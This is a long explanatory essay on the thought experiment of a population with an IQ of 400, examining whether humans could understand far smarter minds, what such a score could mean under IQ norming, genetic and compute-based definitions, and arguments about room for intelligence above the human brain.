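# The thought experiment of a population with an IQ of 400, and whether people could understand its thinking

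## The thought experiment and its argument

The thought experiment of a population with an IQ of 400 is a way to compare human intelligence with intelligence far above it. One imagines a society where an IQ of 400 is normal and ordinary people think much better than any human ever has, then considers how the reasoning of someone like Einstein would seem to them. The usual answer is that it would seem limited, much as the great fortunes of the past seem limited now. A second claim often accompanies this one, that humans could not understand how members of such a society think.

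Intelligence here means the general ability to learn, reason, plan and solve problems. IQ is a test score that ranks a person among people of the same age, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average) of 15 points. An IQ of 400 would be 20 standard deviations above the average, far beyond what any test can measure, so the number is best taken as shorthand for "very far above us". *Superintelligence FAQ* defines a superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human. Many writers use a stricter definition, under which it must greatly exceed the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Most of them have future AI systems in mind, but the imagined population would also qualify.

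The thought experiment assumes that minds can be roughly ranked by intelligence. The research group AI Impacts uses such a ranking as an intuition, but concedes that nobody has a general measure of intelligence that is meaningful across all possible minds.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Intelligence can exist far above the human maximum.
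2. To a population at that level, the reasoning of the smartest humans would look limited.
3. This change would resemble what has happened to the riches of the past, which looked immense to the people of their time and look modest now.
4. So the human idea of brilliance reflects the position of the humans who hold it.

The thought experiment depends on premise 1, which some people dispute. In support of the premise, a 2022 report on power-seeking AI describes the brain as a very specific and limited organ, with constraints on its cell count, energy supply, signal speed, memory and the reliability of its parts. A system free of those constraints could very likely reason and learn much better. The report also points to the variation in ability among humans and between species, and to machines that already match or beat people at particular tasks such as calculation and game-playing. *On Formally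 Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that it is "parochial" to draw a scale of intelligence with a mouse at the far left and Einstein at the far right, as if the most intelligent human had to be near the limit of what a physical system can do.

These are good reasons to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but they give weaker support for the large gap that premise 1 needs. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) treats intelligence as an approximation to some ideal level of performance, so a mind that already approximates the ideal fairly well has little left to gain. The paper doubts that improvement above the human level could go beyond "a small number of degrees". It presents this as a personal doubt and does not claim to have proved a ceiling, but a sceptic could reject premise 1 on the same grounds. If human reasoning is already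 close to the best possible, a population with an IQ of 400 would be quicker than us but perhaps not much better in other ways.

Premise 2 is a separate claim, because a more capable mind need not look down on everything a less capable one has done. Premise 3 is an analogy meant to make premise 2 easier to believe by showing that something can be the greatest of its kind in one age and unimpressive in another.

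The conclusion is clearly right that a reputation for brilliance depends partly on where one stands. Readers of the economics site Econlib (2017) argued about a real case, namely what the rise in test scores over the last century implies about the great thinkers of earlier times. One reader thought sport was a reasonable guide, since today's best athletes would easily beat those of past centuries. Another, who signed as Josh, answered that certain ideas can be discovered only once, so whoever first discovered supply and demand or the normal distribution got credit that no later thinker can earn, however able. Josh's point supports the conclusion in one way, since it makes fame depend on one's place in history. But it also weakens premise 2, because it gives a reason to keep admiring the early discoverers after everyone has learned what they found.

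The conclusion is about how minds rank and does not bear on whether their work is correct. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers would be as sound for readers with an IQ of 400 as it is for us, even if they found it trivial.

### The stronger conclusion

People draw two conclusions from the thought experiment. The weaker is that our idea of brilliance is relative, and the stronger is that humans could not understand such minds at all. Writers tend to assert the stronger one outright. In *The AI Revolution* (2015), a widely read blog essay, Tim Urban observed that we have words for an IQ of 85 or 130 but none for an IQ of 12,952, and held that we can no more grasp superintelligence of that order than a bumblebee can grasp Keynesian economics. The blog post *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* reproduces the passage. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum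 (2014) asked what a human a thousand times more intelligent than the brightest ever born would be like, and replied that "we can hardly guess". They suggested that to find a creature a thousand times less intelligent than ourselves, we would have to go back along the evolutionary tree to a lizard or perhaps an insect. In the same passage they called the attempt to quantify intelligence highly misleading, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that depends on the factor of a thousand.

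A recent version of the argument mixes up failing to predict something with failing to understand it when someone explains it. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) reports the view of certain "speculators" that feats which seem physically impossible to us only seem so because we are 800 IQ points too dumb to work them out. Their example is a chimpanzee who feels safe from humans up a tree and could never have predicted arrows, ladders or helicopters. The chimpanzee may well be unable to understand a helicopter too, but people in 1800 also did not foresee helicopters, and an engineer could have explained one to them.

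A simple example shows that the stronger conclusion does not follow from the four steps. A teacher asks a class of ten-year-olds for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The pupils add them one at a time, and they consider the fastest adder brilliant. A visiting mathematician instead pairs the numbers, 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on. This makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050.

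Each step of the argument has a parallel in that classroom. Some people have far more mathematical ability than the best pupil in the class. The fastest adder's method looks limited to the visitor, and the adder's standing falls, as an old fortune's does once larger ones are common. The class's idea of brilliance depended on its own level of ability. But the pupils still understand the visitor. Once they have seen the pairs, they can explain why the method works, and a few will try it on the numbers from 1 to 1,000.

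The pupils have human brains and might grow up to be mathematicians, whereas we will not grow up to have an IQ of 400, so the classroom is no evidence that such a mind could explain itself to us. But it does show that all four steps can hold while the less able party understands perfectly well. Anyone who wants the stronger conclusion, that we could not understand such a mind, has to add a premise, roughly that some of its reasoning depends on concepts, or on amounts of memory, that humans cannot acquire however patiently someone explains. That premise may be true, but nothing in steps 1 to 4 supports it.

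The same distinction comes up in arguments about machine intelligence. In *Why do people think humans are stupid*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, DragonGod asked whether a machine with general intelligence could think a thought that no human could ever understand. A commenter who restated the question added "not in a billion years, not ever" to make the standard clear. Others thought the question was beside the point, because a machine with a massive but merely quantitative advantage could still be powerful enough to destroy us. Both sides can be right. A large gap in ability is enough to make a smarter mind dangerous, whether or not people can understand it.

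### Why the answer matters

People who hope to supervise a smarter mind, or just to trust it, need to know whether they could follow its reasons. If only the weaker conclusion is true, the mind would outclass them as a surgeon outclasses a patient, who can still ask why an operation is necessary and understand some of the answer. If the stronger conclusion is true, at least some of the mind's answers would be useless to them, however honestly and patiently it explained. Supervisors would then have to rely on something other than understanding, such as the mind's record of success.

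This concern is about as old as the serious literature on the subject. The British statistician I. J. Good raised it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The essay came from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a footnote of his that the blog flyingpenguin reproduces in *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He thought human survival depended on building one early, on the condition that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. This condition is more demanding than it looks, because such instructions help only if the people who receive them understand them well enough to act on them, and preferably well enough to notice if they are bad.

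Good believed that the first such machine would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry and that a theory of the human brain would explain part of its behaviour. He expected machines to design the later ones, and he wrote of these, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good was declining to guess the principles in advance, which leaves open whether he could have learned them afterwards if a machine had explained them.

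### Relatives of the thought experiment

The argument in the form given above, with its population at IQ 400 and its comparison with wealth, has no identified author. Parts of it appear in Good's essay and in several other documented arguments.

Poul Anderson's novel *Brain Wave*, serialized in 1953 and published as a book in 1954, is the closest in setting. The Earth drifts out of a region of space that had dampened nerve cell activity, and within weeks every animal, including humans, is about five times as intelligent. The blurb on the library e-book service OverDrive refers to "people with IQs of 400" who must live with institutions designed for lesser minds. Publishers have used different numbers, evidently chosen to sound enormous rather than to be exact. Hachette's *Brain Wave* page gives the commonplace IQ as 500, and the *Brain Wave* page on the bibliography site Author Wars lists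 foreign editions titled *IK 400* (1959 and 1975) and *Quoziente 1000* (1955).

Anderson's plot illustrates the weaker conclusion. Archie Brock, a mentally disabled farmhand, becomes a genius by the old standard, but his neighbours still think him a simpleton because they have become more intelligent too.

Premise 2 resembles a claim in a written exchange of 7 February 2006 between Rudy Rucker, a mathematician and novelist, and Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, published in 2012 as *A Dialogue on Intelligence*. Rucker proposed people with an IQ of 1,000, "whatever that might actually mean", and named them kiqqies. Wolfram expected that many more things would seem trivial to them and not worth doing. He did not think they would run out of hard problems, because the only way to learn the outcome of some processes is to carry out every step, and any mind with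 finite resources will meet some that are too long for it.

Wolfram also came near the stronger conclusion. He wrote that ordinary people would be like apes wondering why zoo visitors are talking on cellphones. Rucker told him to be careful about comparing people to apes. On a walk at dusk, Rucker said, he had asked himself what a vastly larger mind would have that he lacked, and decided that it could analyse the trees' motion in more depth but would still be looking at trees. Wolfram's comparison also fits poorly with his own account of what makes a kiqqie clever. He described someone who sees more connections because they can carry a computation further before losing attention, and it is not obvious that this would make their results impossible to explain.

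In October 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu published *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* in the magazine Nautilus. He argued from genetics that humans with IQs "of order 1,000" are possible in principle, though he doubted that scores have any meaning in that range. The abilities he imagined are stronger versions of human ones, including nearly perfect recall and several trains of thought at once. Hsu opened with the Soviet physicist Lev Landau's scale for ranking theorists, in which a number lower by one meant ten times the impact. Landau ranked himself at 2.5 and, late in life, at 2. He gave Einstein 0.5, or roughly thirty times the impact of the older Landau. Hsu suggested that the scale could continue well past Einstein, which is premise 1 with a hint of premise 2.

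Hsu also remarked that he cannot imagine having made many other physicists' contributions. He was a professor of theoretical physics, so he presumably understood many of them. If so, he was like the ten-year-olds with the mathematician, able to understand ideas he could not have found himself.

The following spring, subscribers to the Extropy mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of human enhancement and other far-future technology, discussed the question in a thread called *What would an IQ of 500 or 1000 look like?* (2015). Much of the later argument already appears in the surviving messages of 25 and 26 May, which are short and informal. A participant named Jason framed the question in terms of rarity, asking how smart the smartest human would be if 10^20 or 10^30 were born naturally. David Lubkin saw two possibilities, which could both be true. Human biology may have a maximum, in which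 case the best of 10^30 people might be no different from the best of 10^12. Or rare combinations of genes may produce abilities that have never occurred and of which "we have no clue". Lubkin also considered the low end of the scale, where an IQ of 10 is far rarer than an IQ of 15, and doubted that anyone could tell two such people apart.

Another participant, Rafal, worried that a test that could identify such a person and rule out lucky guesses would need so many questions that candidates might spend weeks on it. Lubkin replied that physical measurements that correlate with IQ, such as the speed of nerve signals, might one day replace tests.

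A participant named Anders compared our view of a superintelligence with an animal's view of us. Lubkin responded by asking why we would call these incomprehensible minds superintelligences, since whether a mind is "super" is a judgment. When a person does something that mystifies us, we may call that person brilliant, but we may just as easily call them crazy. According to step 4 of the argument, our idea of brilliance depends on our position when we look at our own best minds. Lubkin's point is that it would also depend on our position when we look at minds above our own, and that someone who could not follow a mind's reasons would have to choose between those words by its effects alone.

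## What an IQ of 400 would mean

An IQ score starts as the number of points a person earns on questions about words, numbers, shapes and patterns. The test's publisher first gives the test to a norm group, a sample of people who represent the whole population. It then ranks each later test-taker against the members of that group who are the same age, and converts the rank to a point on the bell curve, a symmetrical curve with most people near the middle and very few at the ends. Someone who outscores half of the norm group members their age gets 100. Outscoring 84 percent of them gives 115, one standard deviation higher, and outscoring about 98 percent gives 130.

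IQ scores follow a bell curve because test-makers chose that shape. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that test-makers rank the total scores and then fit the ranks to the curve. The step from 85 to 100 is therefore as big as the step from 130 to 145 only by definition. The standard deviation of 15 points is also a choice. The psychologist Raymond Cattell gave his 1949 test a standard deviation of 24 points, and on his scale 400 would be 12.5 standard deviations above the average instead of 20.

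### How rare a score of 400 would be

On the usual scale, an IQ of 400 is 20 standard deviations above the average. In a normal distribution, roughly one person in 4 × 10^88 would score that high or higher. Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so a norm group big enough to include one such person would need hundreds of millions of people for every atom.

The same calculation can also convert a rank to a score. The top rank among the 8 billion people now alive is 6.3 standard deviations above the average, or an IQ of about 195. Counting everyone who has ever lived, perhaps 100 billion people, raises the top score only to about 201. Even the top scorer among the 10^30 people Jason imagined on the Extropy list would have an IQ of only about 272.

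Real tests stop well below these numbers. The second edition of the Differential Ability Scales, a test for children, has a maximum score of 170, and its publisher normed it on 3,480 children. A group of that size should include about five children who score above 145, while a score of 170 should occur about once in 650,000 children. The top of the scale therefore depends more on the assumed curve than on any child the publisher tested. Lower scores are noisy too. In one comparison of three published tests, the same pupil scored 125, 110 and 105.

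### Norming the test on the imagined population

If psychologists in the imagined population normed an IQ test on their own people, the average person there would score 100, because the test is scaled to make that the average. If their abilities varied as much as ours do, an average human would be 20 standard deviations below their average and would score minus 200. The best human alive, at 195 on our norms, would score minus 105.

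Nobody's ability has changed between the two tests. The average human's score of minus 200 also depends on the assumption that abilities in the imagined population vary as widely as ours. If they varied three times as widely, an average human would be less than 7 of their standard deviations below their average and would score 0. A population can have an average score of 400 only on a test normed on a different population.

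When publishers revise an IQ test, they draw a new norm group and set its average score to 100. When the new group takes the old test, it nearly always averages above 100. This rise in scores is called the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn, and over the last century it has been as large as 30 points in some cases. An average person today might therefore score 130 by the norms of a century ago.

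*On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) quotes a long passage in which Flynn says that some skills improved enormously while others hardly moved, and that different abilities rise and fall together only among people who live in the same social setting. He did not conclude that people in 1900 were dull. If a 30-point gap between two generations cannot be interpreted like a 30-point gap between two neighbours, the 300-point gap between us and the imagined population is unlikely to have a straightforward interpretation.

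### The older ratio score

The first IQ scores were quotients. Following a suggestion the German psychologist William Stern made in 1912, testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. Mental age is the age at which the average child performs equally well. On this scale, a four-year-old who performs as well as the average sixteen-year-old would score 400. She would be astonishing for her age, but a society of adults who thought like her would think only as well as average sixteen-year-olds.

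The ratio of mental age to actual age doesn't work for adults. A thirty-year-old with an IQ of 400 would need a mental age of 120, but average performance on these tests stops rising around the end of adolescence, so there is no higher standard at 120. David Wechsler, whose first test appeared in 1939, popularised the rank-based scores that replaced the ratio.

An IQ of 400 therefore doesn't correspond to any measured amount of ability on either method. An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which of them scratches which. Corundum (9) is about twice as hard as topaz (8), while diamond (10) is about four times as hard as corundum, but nobody could learn this from the ranks. Mineralogists can measure hardness in other ways. Someone would have to find a similar independent measure of intelligence to give an IQ of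 400 a meaning.

### Counting genes

Stephen Hsu proposes counting gene variants. His argument depends on the assumptions that thousands of variants each have a small effect on intelligence and that these effects roughly add up.

Hsu's Nautilus article supports the first assumption with a study of more than 100,000 people, which found no variant that changed IQ by even one point. Large effects would have been easy to find, so thousands of variants must account for the differences between people. His estimate of about 10,000 is much less certain, because it comes from a comparison of several thousand people in which his group looked for a signal of about 40 genetic differences per standard deviation against background noise of 50 to 100.

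Suppose each of 10,000 variants has a version that raises intelligence slightly and a version that lowers it slightly, and that people inherit these versions at random. People will then typically differ from the average by about the square root of 10,000, or 100 variants, which Hsu treats as one standard deviation. He places the mathematician John von Neumann at perhaps 6 standard deviations above average, with about 600 more favourable versions than the average person. Someone with every favourable version would be about 100 standard deviations above average, which is where the IQs above 1,000 come from.

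For simplicity, this leaves out how common each version is, which matters a good deal. Elsewhere in the same notes, Hsu gives an example in which the unfavourable version of each variant has a frequency of 10 percent. The average person then carries about 1,000 unfavourable versions, and a person 3 standard deviations above the average carries about 900. One standard deviation therefore corresponds to about 33 variants, and a person with no unfavourable versions would be only 30 standard deviations above the average, with an IQ of about 550. An IQ of 400 would still be possible, with about 330 unfavourable versions.

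Hsu supports the second assumption, that effects add up, first with IQ correlations between relatives. The correlation is 0.82 for identical twins raised together, 0.47 for full siblings, who share about half their variable genes, and 0.05 for unrelated children adopted into the same family. Similarity in IQ roughly follows the share of genes in common, as it should if effects add up. He also cites the results of breeding, such as farm chickens that lay almost one egg a day, while wild chickens lay about one a month. In a maize experiment that has run for more than 100 generations, the strains bred for high and low oil content now differ by 32 of the original standard deviations.

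The maize result is impressive, although 32 standard deviations is the distance between a strain bred for more oil and one bred for less, and neither need have moved that far from the starting point. Oil also differs from intelligence in that a chemist can measure the oil in a kernel without knowing how the kernel ranks among others, so 32 standard deviations of oil is a definite amount. In Hsu's argument, anyone trying to measure intelligence at that distance could count only the variants.

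The main objection is that genetic effects that add up within the present population might not add up far outside it. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, found that additive effects usually account for more than half of the genetic variation in a trait, and often for nearly all of it. But they also showed that this is expected even when genes interact, as long as many of the variants are rare, so the present population is a poor guide to whether the effects would keep adding up.

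In a version of one of their models, either of two variants raises a trait when a person has two copies of it, but the gains cancel in anyone with two copies of both. If each variant has a frequency of 10 percent, almost nobody has two copies of both, and adding the separate effects accounts for 88 percent of the genetic variation. A researcher would reasonably conclude that the effects add up and recommend combining the variants, but the combination would produce no gain. If each variant had a frequency of 50 percent, addition would account for none of the variation, even though the biology would be the same. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*, a more recent study, likewise treats the measured size of gene interactions as dependent on how common the variants are.

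Hsu allows that the underlying biology may be highly nonlinear, and his case for additivity relies on the variants being rare. He has a partial answer, which is that his ideal genome mostly removes rare harmful versions, and pairs of the common versions that remain are already widespread in people. But this does not address the total number of unfavourable versions removed. In his example, someone at von Neumann's level carries about 800, and hardly anyone has ever carried fewer. If the gains began to shrink at 700, no study of living people could detect it, yet an IQ of 400 requires them to continue down to 330. The genetic argument gives a reason to think that people could be much more able than anyone has yet been, but no reason to trust the figure of 400.

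### Counting computation

A 2026 proposal uses computing power instead to define an IQ of 400. In the model behind many modern IQ tests, the chance that a person answers a question correctly rises with ability along an S-shaped curve. For a typical question, it goes from 10 percent to 90 percent over about 50 IQ points. AI systems' success rates on tests follow a similar curve, rising from low to high as the effective compute used in training (the amount of computation, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grows about tenfold. Matching the two curves equates each tenfold increase in effective compute with 50 IQ points, though the proposal allows for anything from 25 to 100.

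At that rate, going from an IQ of 100 to 400 takes six tenfold increases in compute, or a million times as much. Going to 1,000 takes eighteen tenfold increases. The author estimates that a computer powered by the sun's whole output could provide about 25 tenfold increases over the world's present AI chips. He or she puts the highest IQ that anyone could build in the solar system at around 2,000 and calls talk of an IQ of 3,000 highly implausible. An IQ of 400 is quite modest by comparison, and is in the middle of the 300 to 500 range that the author considers realistic for AI systems in the early 2030s if present trends roughly continue. Because the scale is logarithmic, scores can be compared by their differences but not their ratios, as with chess ratings.

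This is a real attempt to say what the number would measure, but other estimates of the exchange rate between compute and IQ vary widely. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from an AI safety research group, estimates about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, for each tenfold increase in compute, with "huge error bars". This figure is not quite comparable, because it refers to the spread of ability within a profession and assumes that some of the compute goes into running more copies of the AI at higher speed. The post also reports estimates of 2 to 4 standard deviations, based on the training record of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, and 2 to 6, based on the correlation between brain size and IQ. Across these estimates, an IQ of 400 could mean anywhere from about 2,000 to about 5 × 10^16 times the compute behind an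 average mind.

Actual test scores support the low end. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project gives AI models an IQ test that he keeps offline so that they cannot have seen the answers. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026. Effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year in that period, so scores rose 15 to 20 points per tenfold increase. The proposal's author treats this as a lower bound, arguing that the models' abilities are so uneven that a whole-test score understates their progress.

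A deeper problem is that the scale does not seem to fit the human IQ differences from which it takes its units. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) observes that the number of neurons in human brains varies less than twofold, so a tenfold difference in raw computation cannot explain a 50-point gap between two people. The proposal's author concedes this and suggests that some brains may use better algorithms or devote more of their neurons to abstract thought. Either could be true, but then the compute scale is an analogy between two sets of curves, and nobody has shown that they have the same cause.

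The curves depend partly on the people who build AI tests. They aim for a difficulty that current models can almost manage, which affects how quickly models master a test. The S-shape is also an assumption. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* examines an index that the research organisation Epoch AI computes in much the same way as a modern IQ score, and argues that other curves would fit the data just as well but change the distances between models. Epoch's index first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later 150, only because Epoch had changed the units.

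### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Hsu and the compute proposal both assume that intelligence is a single thing that a mind can have more or less of. The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and says that no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is poor at most of what humans do well. Kelly thinks minds differ in so many ways that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

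Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the objection more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are a great many possible goals and environments, someone has to decide how much each one counts to get a single score. They argue that any such decision is arbitrary because another set of weights, about as plausible, will always give a very different result. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities far above ours with errors that few humans would make, and they deny that an IQ test shows anything general about a nonhuman mind.

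Their worry about weights proved justified in the most rigorous attempt at a universal measure. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a mind's intelligence as the reward it can expect across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. How simple an environment is depends on the reference computer used to describe it. Hutter and Jan Leike showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of reference computer can push AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, arbitrarily close to the bottom of the scale, or lift any program arbitrarily close to the top.

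Notes from the Circus goes further and argues that no one has shown that intelligence is a quantity. The essay draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller ones, as a long distance is made up of short ones. Researchers have to find out whether an attribute has that structure, and in Michell's view psychologists built their tests without doing so.

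The standard reply to all of these critics is that people's scores on different mental tests correlate. People who do well at vocabulary tend to do well at mental arithmetic, rotating shapes in their heads and remembering strings of digits, and psychologists have confirmed this pattern in millions of test results. To get a single number from it, Hsu describes giving many people a set of tests and treating each person's scores as the coordinates of a point. The points form an elongated cloud, and a person's position along its length is the general factor, or *g*. Different sets of tests give somewhat different versions of *g*, but these correlate with each other at about 0.7 to 0.8.

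This is a good answer to anyone who thinks IQ is arbitrary among humans, but its implications for minds far outside the human range are less clear. Notes from the Circus accepts the correlations but cites a 2006 model by Han van der Maas and colleagues in which they arise without any general ability, because separate skills help each other develop in childhood. A mind that developed in some other way might not show the pattern. However, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* reports that AI models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. This is some evidence for the single scale, but not much, since most of these models learned by similar methods from similar collections of human writing. The objection is therefore stronger against an IQ of 400 for a machine than against the same score for Hsu's engineered people, who would at least have human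 brains.

### Reading the number as "far better at nearly everything"

A looser reading of "an IQ of 400" avoids most of these difficulties. On this reading, the phrase means only that an ordinary member of the population is far better than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. This is the stricter of the two definitions of superintelligence given earlier, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

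The reading needs no common unit, because a mind that beats another at proofs, translation, planning, chess and everything else on a list comes out ahead however anyone weights the list. A few exceptions could reverse the order only if the weights gave them most of the importance. Squirrels beat us at remembering acorns, for example, but we still consider ourselves the better thinkers on the whole.

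If the correlations between human abilities held that far up the scale, a person with an IQ of 400 would be 20 standard deviations above the mean on the general factor. That person would be expected to score 15 standard deviations above the mean on a test that correlates with the general factor at 0.75, and 8 above on a test that correlates at 0.4. The best of 8 billion people on any one test is only 6.3 above, so the best human would be expected to match this person only at skills that correlate with the general factor at about 0.3 or less.

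Kelly would still object that every mind involves trade-offs and that one which does everything cannot outperform specialists. This may well be true, but the reading compares the imagined population with humans, who are not specialists in most of the things they do. A mind could lose to a calculator at arithmetic and still be far better at it than any human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think an AI that outperforms us at nearly everything is much less likely than one with superhuman strengths and remaining weaknesses. Their doubt is about which minds will exist, and a thought experiment can include minds that are unlikely to exist.

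The looser reading doesn't allow any arithmetic with intelligence. Calling the population four times as intelligent as we are then has no meaning, and neither does the human Veitas and Weinbaum asked about, who is a thousand times more intelligent than the brightest ever born. The looser reading also gives us no way to tell whether the gap between Einstein and the population is larger than the gap between Einstein and the rest of us.

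The population could be far better than us only at tasks where the best human performance is well short of the best possible. A careful ten-year-old already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so a player with an IQ of 400 could do no better than draw against her. We cannot tell from the number 400 which tasks leave that much room for improvement.

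## Whether the smartest humans would look limited to such a population

Most problems that people care about are larger than noughts and crosses. Nobody knows the best possible performance in mathematics, medicine or engineering, so the argument that a mind could outperform the smartest humans has to start from the brain and how it evolved.

### Room above the human brain

*Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an AI Impacts reprint of a passage from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, lists some of the brain's physical limits. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs about 2 billion cycles a second. Anything the brain does in under a second can use no more than about a hundred steps in sequence, so it relies on doing many things at once. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels at 300 million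 metres a second. People can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at a time.

The limit on working memory probably matters most, because it restricts which relationships a person can see at a glance. Someone with five ideas in mind has 10 pairs to compare, while someone with fifty would have 1,225. Bostrom suggests that a mind with more working memory might grasp by intuition what people can only work out by slow calculation. But a brain with ten times as much working memory would have to do over a hundred times as much work if it compared every pair automatically.

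*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about the dangers of superintelligence, estimates how much faster a computer could think than a person. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. Even if a computer needed a thousand operations in a row to do the work of one nerve pulse, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The estimate leaves out the processing that determines whether a neuron fires, and scientists do not agree on how much of it there is. It also assumes that somebody already knows how to make a computer think as a person does.

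The argument from speed applies only to machines. A biological population with an IQ of 400, like the one Hsu imagines, would still have slow neurons, so its advantage would have to come from bigger brains, better wiring or fewer harmful mutations. There is some reason to think human brains could improve in these ways too. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts, but these limits have little to do with how well a brain could think if it were larger or had more energy.

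Bostrom also argues from history that humans are "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", a line quoted on organism.earth's page of Bostrom quotations. The idea is that intelligence rose slowly among our ancestors, and civilisation followed soon after one species became just clever enough for it. A few thousand years is very little time for evolution, so we should still be close to that minimum.

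The LessWrong post *How minimal is our intelligence?* compares this idea with the archaeology and traces the date of civilisation to food, whereas the idea implies that the date depended on intelligence. Ur, in what is now southern Iraq, was a trading village around 4000 BCE and the centre of a city-state by 3000 BCE. A city needs enough food to last through bad years, which requires several kinds of grain and somewhere to store them. People were storing grain in crude stone pits by 9500 BCE, and by 6000 BCE they had buildings that could keep 80 tons in good condition for four years or more. This process began only when the climate settled after the last glacial period, about 12,000 years ago.

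People built no cities during an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago. The post attributes this to diet rather than a lack of intelligence. The brain needs a certain fatty acid to develop, and people at that time got it from fish. The gene that let them make it from other foods, and so move away from the lakes and rivers of central Africa, appeared only about 80,000 years ago. Even with all of today's genes for intelligence, people might therefore not have built cities much sooner.

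One commenter doubted that Ur was the beginning of anything, because conquerors have usually destroyed their rivals' records and taken credit for their inventions. The post's author replied that it is much harder to remove a large city from the ground than from the written record.

The post shows that the absence of cities is poor evidence that people 130,000 years ago were less intelligent than we are, though it doesn't show that they were equally intelligent. This is enough to undermine the claim that we are at the minimum, but premise 1 doesn't need that claim. If humans could have built cities 100,000 years before they did, we would be somewhat above the threshold, but there would still be no reason to expect the first species across it to be near the top.

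*We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, a 2024 essay by James Miles in the magazine Philosophy Now, argues that no species is more intelligent than humans. Cleverer primates are better at cheating one another, he says, which makes large groups unstable. Baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, while chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. In his account, the need to keep a group together limits animal intelligence. Humans escaped this limit through language, because shared ideas could unite people who were not related. But once culture holds groups together, Miles argues, natural selection has nothing left to act on and intelligence stops rising. He concludes that any intelligent aliens would have stopped at the same point, with an average IQ of about 100.

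The last step is doubtful even as biology. Culture changes what natural selection favours but doesn't stop it. The ability to digest milk as an adult, for example, spread among peoples who kept cattle. And if selection for intelligence did stop when culture began, we would learn only where evolution left the average human, not what a brain can do. Plenty of people score 145, so the average is not a limit on brains. Miles himself describes us as the smartest beings that the universe can reach "naturally", which leaves out engineered people and machines.

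A ceiling on what any mind could achieve would be a much more serious obstacle to premise 1. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* suggests there may be such a ceiling, expressing doubt that much improvement is possible above our level. Nobody has found a way to test that for thinking in general. In chess, where people can measure performance, the best humans turned out to be far below what was possible.

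### From the average person to Einstein

Premise 2 requires the population to be far enough above us that our best thinkers look limited. One popular argument for this premise is that our best thinkers are barely ahead of everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, made this argument in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. He first draws the everyday scale of intelligence, with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Then he draws a longer scale that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, places the village idiot and Einstein close together, and continues far past Einstein.

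Yudkowsky's reason is that the two men have brains of almost the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain is much less similar to either. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he thought that end of the scale belonged to things like computers the size of planets.

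Yudkowsky adds that a chimpanzee could not tell Einstein from the village idiot, and that our descendants may not see much of a difference either. The chimpanzee, however, fails to see the difference because it is less intelligent than both men. Our descendants might care less about the difference, but if they are more intelligent than both, they should see it easily, just as a chess master can rank the members of a school club better than the members can rank each other.

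The diagram also shows how similar brains are in design, and similar designs can perform very differently. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander discussed this problem in 2017 on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He had found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing. If the human range is narrow, as it claims, a machine that reaches the level of the village idiot should pass Einstein almost at once. But Katja Grace of AI Impacts had collected data showing that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best.

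Go had seemed to fit the prediction better. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who gave it an 11-stone head start, and in 2016 a program beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Alexander had used this example in his *Superintelligence FAQ*. But Grace's data showed that Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before the final jump.

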